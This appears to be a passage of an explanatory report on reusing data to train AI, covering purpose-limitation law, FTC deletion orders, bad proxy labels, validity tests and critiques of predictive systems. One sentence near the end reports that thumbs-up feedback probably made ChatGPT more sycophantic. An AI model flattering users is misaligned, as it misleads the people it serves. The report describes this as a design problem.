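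Article 10 requires providers to manage their training data in a way that suits the system's purpose. They have to consider how they collected the data, where it came from and, if it is personal, the original purpose of its collection. They also have to state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, look for gaps and examine possible biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

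This could expose a bad proxy, though it doesn't ban reuse or replace the compatibility test. A provider that used health care cost as a proxy for health need would have to state the assumption that cost measures need, and someone could then challenge it. But the duty to examine bias is vague. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the Act leaves developers to work out which biases matter and how much checking is enough.

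Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### Broken promises and deleted models in the United States

The main federal law on the subject, the Federal Trade Commission Act, prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Neither test requires a new purpose to be compatible with the old one, but a company that promises to use data for one purpose and then uses it for another may be acting deceptively.

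The photo storage company Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on. For most users, the feature was on by default and could not be turned off. The company also kept photos after people closed their accounts, and it used users' images to develop face recognition software for business customers. Under a settlement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts and the models it had developed with users' pictures.

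Deleting only the photos would have left Everalbum with most of the benefit, since a trained model works without its training data. The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected data from children without proper parental permission. WW had to destroy any algorithms derived from that data and pay $1.5 million.

The FTC has also ordered deletion in an unfairness case, where the main problem was careless and inaccurate use of a system rather than a broken promise about data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The system wrongly flagged thousands of people, and staff followed or confronted innocent customers as a result. In 2023 the company agreed to stop using such systems for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them.

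These orders came from settlements, so courts have hardly tested how far the remedy extends. The law is also weak against companies that promise very little, because a company that openly reserves the right to train on everything may avoid deceiving anyone, even if few customers read the terms. Some states go further, such as California, whose privacy law limits businesses to uses that consumers would reasonably expect, unless consumers agree to more.

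American hospitals have more freedom than European ones. Federal health privacy rules let hospitals share records without patients' permission after removing identifying details to a set standard. The University of Chicago gave Google such records for research on predictive models, and a patient sued, arguing that Google could work out who the patients were. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the patient had not shown actual harm.

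### New terms for chatbots

Chatbot users type in medical worries, draft contracts and complaints about their bosses to get answers. Whether the chatbot's provider may also train on these conversations depends largely on its terms and settings. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users opt out of training since 2023, but training is on by default for ordinary consumer accounts.

Anthropic previously did not train on consumers' conversations by default. In August 2025 it announced that it would ask users of its Claude chatbot whether to allow such training, using a switch that was already on. Anyone who left it on also agreed to let the company keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change covered only new conversations and old ones that the user resumed. Business customers had separate terms.

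Leaving out untouched conversations lowers the legal risk. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms to allow AI training on data it had collected under stricter promises. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that people must actively agree for consent to be valid, so a switch that is on by default doesn't count. A company with such a switch needs another legal basis, usually legitimate interest, and the switch then serves as a way to object.

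### Do purpose limits make sense for AI?

People tell a doctor things they would hide from an employer. If they expected any record to end up in any model, some would say less, and the records would become less useful for both treatment and training. Engelmann and Nissenbaum defend a related theory, contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by its sender, recipient, purpose and type of data. They think it suits AI better than rules based only on lists of sensitive data, since a model may infer something sensitive from data that looks harmless.

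Critics say purpose limits obstruct useful research. The research presumption addresses much of this concern, but researchers still need an exception to use health data, and national rules differ. A rare-disease study that needs patients from ten countries may have to satisfy ten sets of rules.

General-purpose models pose a harder problem because they have no specific purpose. The same chatbot can write code, discuss symptoms and draft a letter to a landlord. If "developing a chatbot" is specific enough, the requirement excludes very little, but if it isn't, developers could hardly train such models on personal data at all. In its opinion, the EDPB accepts the broad description and relies mostly on the balancing test. Regulators can still distinguish between sources, for example by treating private messages more strictly than published articles, but they can no longer judge each use of the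 model in advance.

### Lawful data can still be the wrong data

The compatibility test concerns fairness to the people in the data, so a model trained on a dataset that passes the test can still learn the wrong thing. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applications, using its own admission files from earlier years. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. This happened even though the school had created the files for almost exactly the same purpose, selecting students.

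Asking for consent can bias the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 emergency patients return within a month because their condition was worse than it seemed. The hospital asks all 10,000 for permission to train a model on their records. Of the patients who returned, 60% agree, while 90% of the others do. The training data then contains 600 returns among 8,700 patients, or 6.9%, although the true rate is 10%. A model trained on this data will underestimate the risk unless the developers correct for the difference.

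Data can also be technically suitable for a new purpose without being lawful to use for it. Everalbum's users had supplied a large and varied collection of real photographs, which is good material for training face recognition. The FTC did not allege that the resulting software was bad at recognising faces, and Everalbum would have had to delete it however accurate it was.

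## How can a bad proxy be found and repaired?

A model can accurately predict the labels in a lawful dataset even when those labels measure the wrong thing. Testing on held-out data won't reveal the fault, because the held-out labels share it. Social scientists have long had the same difficulty, since they study constructs, which are things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. A target such as health need is also a construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) urge developers to follow social scientists in stating the construct, explaining how the recorded quantity is supposed to relate to it, and testing that claim before anyone uses the numbers.

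### Stating the assumption and testing it

Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One widely used model assumes that a pupil's score is the sum of the district average, the effects of the pupil's present and past teachers, and random error. Writing out this assumption makes its gaps easy to see. For example, the formula has no term for illness or trouble at home.

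A measurement is reliable if it stays the same when the construct stays the same. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, far more than teaching ability is likely to change. Britain's Universal Credit system had a similar fault because it added up a claimant's pay over a month whose start date depended on when the person claimed. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, the system could record the claimant's earnings as £2,000 a month. Its developers could have found the fault by shifting the start date and checking whether the result changed.

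Convergent validity means that a measurement agrees with other measurements of the same construct. A model for rating teachers gave Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, a low score that conflicted with excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measurements are sound. Jacobs and Wallach point out that scores from COMPAS, the risk tool used in Florida, would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests as crimes.

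Discriminant validity means that a measurement doesn't track some other construct more closely than it should. A correlation with race therefore means little without an estimate of how large it should be. Jacobs and Wallach's example is the Optum algorithm, which predicted health care costs. Of the patients it selected, 18% were Black, compared with about 12% of the sample. Black Americans have worse health on average, so some difference is expected, and the 18% figure alone is weak evidence of bias. Obermeyer and colleagues showed the bias clearly by comparing how ill Black and White patients were at the same score.

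Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so no single check can establish it. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) turn these ideas into questions to ask before building a predictive tool. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same ideas to language models that grade other models' answers.

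### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston has turned discriminant validity into a statistical test. The tester names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the target, and an impermissible outcome that the algorithm should not be predicting. For a law school's admissions model, grades and passing the bar exam are permissible, and race is not. For a tool that diagnoses depression, the impermissible outcome could be anxiety, which often accompanies depression but may need different treatment. Some correlation with the impermissible outcome is normal, but the algorithm passes only if it predicts the permissible outcomes better.

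1. Using people set aside for the purpose, the tester converts the algorithm's score into a probability of each outcome. This is calibration.
2. For each remaining person and each outcome, the tester calculates a loss, such as −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened.
3. The tester ranks each person's losses. If the impermissible outcome tends to have the largest loss, by more than chance would explain, the algorithm passes.

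Calibration matters because the outcomes may differ greatly in how common they are. Coston trained a model on test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would get above-median first-year grades. Half of them do by definition, but 93% of the students in the data were white. The model's raw scores are therefore a poor match for the proportion of white students, even if they can be used to tell who is white. The model passed the test for race without calibration but failed it with calibration. A version trained to hide race also failed. The calibrated model passed the test for gender.

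However, calibration does not remove the effect of how common an outcome is. After calibration, a score made of random numbers would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would seem to predict race better despite containing no information about race. The ordinary model's failure is still worrying because its AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for the bar exam and 0.63 for first-year grades. The failure of the version trained to hide race is much harder to interpret, because its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with any of the three permissible outcomes.

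Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest as the permissible outcome. COMPAS failed the test on age (being under 25) and narrowly failed it on race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Since the under-25s were a minority, part of the result for age may again reflect how common the outcome was.

Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small. If an algorithm keeps failing on larger samples, developers should reconsider the choice of target before they adjust the model. Passing the test doesn't show that the target is valid either. An algorithm could predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race, and re-arrest could still be a bad measure of crime.

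### Tracing how a label came about

Finding out that a label is wrong doesn't explain why. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including the earlier decisions that helped produce the data. For a tool that advises judges on releasing defendants, the diagram reveals five possible problems:

- **Measurement error:** police don't arrest everyone who reoffends.
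- **Intervention effects:** the judge's decision can change what the defendant does later.
- **Selective labels:** no record shows what detained defendants would have done if released.
- **Selection bias:** judges release some kinds of people more often than others.
- **Confounding:** a judge may notice something in court that is missing from the file and that also affects reoffending, such as a supportive family.

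A model that estimates the calories in a photographed meal can suffer only from measurement error, because the estimate doesn't change the meal.

Developers often train a model to predict the label directly. Guerdan and colleagues split the task into two steps. A measurement model first estimates the unseen target from the recorded facts, decisions and proxies, and a prediction model then learns to forecast that estimate. Held-out data can test the forecast but not the measurement model, because the true target is missing from all the data. The measurement model therefore depends on assumptions, which differ from method to method.

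| Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Predict the proxy directly | The proxy equals the target |
| Use experts' decisions where they consistently agree, and recorded outcomes elsewhere | Experts who agree are right |
| Estimate what would have happened under a different decision | The data include everything that affected both decision and outcome |
| Infer the target from several proxies | The proxies' errors are unrelated |

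The diagram can't show whether an assumption is true. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which developers imagine that the model predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. For Optum's algorithm, most of the important concerns would have remained, because even perfect forecasts of cost would have ranked patients unfairly.

They also recommend sensitivity analysis, which tests how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion changes. Suppose police re-arrest 30% of one group of released defendants and 20% of another. If police catch 60% of the reoffenders in the first group, half of that group reoffended. The second group's true rate is higher than that if police catch fewer than 40% of its reoffenders. A difference that large is plausible, given how much arrest rates for assault differed between Nashville and Memphis.

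### What repairs gain and what they cost

The most direct repair is to measure the target in a random sample. Blood tests for everyone in UK Biobank revealed illnesses that medical records had missed. Britain's welfare department could investigate a sample of inaccurate claims to find out how many were fraudulent. If it checked 400 claims and found fraud in 20%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points overall, but about 12 points for a group with only 40 of those claims. A small sample can therefore reveal a large overall error but may miss bias against a minority.

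Combining proxies is cheaper if the data already exist. If three yes-or-no measures are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if all three are wrong about the same people, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Developers can also train a model on one proxy and check its predictions against the others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did before a change of label removed most of the bias.

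Randomising what users see separates their choices from the system's. Shuffling a few search results provides the probabilities needed for inverse propensity weighting, but it gives some searchers worse results. The only way to learn whether people were glad they clicked is to ask them, but few answer, and those who do may rate flattery highly.

Public institutions can test a whole system by randomising its use. Liu and colleagues describe a trial at Georgia State University in which advice guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial measured the outcome the university cared about, but it took six years. In a trial of a tool that recommended employment programmes, caseworkers mostly ignored the recommendations, so even good predictions could have had little effect.

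Models often perform worse than expected when tested at an outside site. In 2017, Epic, a large American maker of health-record software, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63, according to *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). Liu and colleagues note that the tool missed 67% of sepsis patients while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

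A tool trained on a large dataset still needs local tests. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, another tool for judges, using 1.5 million cases from about 300 places. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the training data, so courts detained too many people. But an outside test helps only if its labels are better or the local conditions differ. A test at a second hospital that also used cost as its label would have confirmed Optum's results.

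Documenting a dataset's origin costs much less. A note that the positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays came from different sources would have warned developers about the hospital markers. But most documentation is descriptive, as Ceccon and colleagues observe, and developers still have to act on it. To help them meet the AI Act's vague duty to examine bias, the researchers propose adding a "data bias profile" with three measurements:

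- the difference between the groups' shares of the data
- how well the other inputs reveal who belongs to which group, measured by AUC
- how much better a model separates good outcomes from bad ones in one group than in the other, which may indicate wrong labels

The researchers tested the idea by adding faults to existing datasets, and each measurement responded to the fault it was meant to detect. Their experiments also show why the second measurement is useful. The researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. The table gives the gap between the two groups in the share of positive cases that a model recognises.

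| Dataset and groups | AUC for revealing the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Employment, white and other | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Wrong labels did less damage when the researchers removed the inputs that best revealed which group a person belonged to. Adding more people from the disadvantaged group did not reliably help. When a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, leaving that group out of training narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, though mostly by less than the normal variation between runs.

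Ceccon and colleagues call the profile a proof of concept. Its measurement of label bias can't distinguish wrong labels from outcomes that are harder to predict in one group. It also requires developers to know who belongs to each group.

### Why it helps to know the spurious feature

Suppose a collection contains 950 pictures of waterbirds on water and 50 of waterbirds on land, with the numbers reversed for landbirds. A developer who knows that the background is the problem can count each of the rare pictures 19 times. Water then appears equally often with both kinds of bird, so it no longer helps the model tell them apart. Many methods for preventing shortcut learning need this kind of knowledge in advance, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*.

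Without it, a developer has to find the spurious feature or make assumptions about it. Some methods assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the relevant ones. They train a simple model, which soon learns the background, and treat the pictures it gets wrong as the exceptions. They then train a second model with more weight on those pictures. But a picture can also be difficult because it is blurred or has the wrong label, and extra weight on wrong labels would make the second model worse. These methods also fail if there are no exceptions. If every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, no weighting can remove the correlation, and the developer needs new or edited pictures.

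Other methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model, and an expert then judges whether those parts are relevant. DeGrave and colleagues relied on radiologists to do this for the COVID-19 X-rays. This works for a visible spurious feature, such as a metal marker, but is less helpful when the feature is a subtle difference between scanners or looks medically sensible, as asthma did.

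### Cristianini's remedies

Cristianini proposes a remedy for each design shortcut, to be applied in selected domains. Where people are entitled to an explanation, lawmakers could require interpretable causal models, even if these are less accurate. Lawmakers might also have to forbid automation where nobody can build such a model. Cristianini thinks this unlikely but worth discussing.

An interpretable model may lose little accuracy when the data consist of a few dozen facts about each person. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a simple model with two inputs predicted re-arrest nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. The loss would be far greater for images and language, because decades of explicit modelling failed there. An interpretable model is also not necessarily causal. The interpretable pneumonia models had learned that asthma was protective, and doctors still had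 to recognise the mistake.

For repurposed data, Cristianini wants developers to care about their "data supply chain" as much as people care about their food supply. Besides certifying datasets for particular uses, developers might have to track every source behind each component of a system. In the most sensitive domains, they could create and check data as rigorously as drug companies do in clinical trials, though Cristianini doubts the industry would pay for this.

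The third remedy is to limit implicit feedback. Where regulators suspect addiction or filter bubbles, they could allow a system to learn only from what users deliberately tell it. Cristianini also wants platforms to separate messages to other people from instructions to the algorithm. Someone who likes a friend's sad news to show sympathy may be unknowingly asking the algorithm for more sad news. A separate button would solve that, but explicit feedback has its own problems. OpenAI found that thumbs-up ratings had probably made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

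Cristianini argues for these remedies but did not test them, and concedes that they will probably cost more and "might well reduce the performance of our systems, and their ease of use".

### The case for not predicting at all

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that some systems should not exist. They use the term "predictive optimization" for the use of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. Their eight case studies include COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, Optum's algorithm and systems for hiring, lending and life insurance.

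They raise seven objections. Four are already familiar: good predictions can lead to bad decisions, labels don't measure what they are meant to, training data don't represent the people a system is used on, and people learn to game the system. The others are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that statistical corrections can't remove unfairness between groups, and that a proper appeals process would use up the savings from automation. In the Netherlands, a welfare fraud system wrongly accused 30,000 parents who had no effective way to challenge it, and the government eventually resigned.

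Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and developers should have to justify each one before using it. In response to Kleinberg and colleagues' umbrella argument, they report finding no real problem in which prediction alone was enough to choose the best intervention.

The evidence makes a stronger case for putting the burden of proof on developers than for a general ban. The eight cases were chosen for their serious consequences, and much of the evidence is partial or comes from similar systems. Wang and colleagues themselves allow exceptions. They see little harm in a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday, but demand much more from a court deciding whom to detain.

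Human decisions rest on proxies too. A judge who doesn't know a defendant relies on the criminal record and the defendant's manner in court, and an admissions officer relies on grades. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and biased. Liu and colleagues add that an institution without a model usually falls back on staff discretion or crude categories, which may match its goals no better than a model would. They cite a 2022 study by Johnson and Zhang, which found that priority rules for housing vouchers combine local ties and health needs with ideas about who deserves help.

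This reply means that critics have to compare a model with whatever would replace it, but it doesn't show that the model would do better. In Allegheny County, staff decisions produced a smaller racial gap in investigations than the algorithm alone would have. Crude rules can also have advantages. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Age is a poor proxy for careful driving, but teenagers know when they will qualify, and they can't improve their chances by moving to a richer neighbourhood.

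Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery when a resource is scarce and success is hard to predict. Everyone who meets a minimum standard would have an equal chance. This could suit university places or research grants. They accept that it would be much harder to defend for bail, where people expect courts to treat similar defendants alike.
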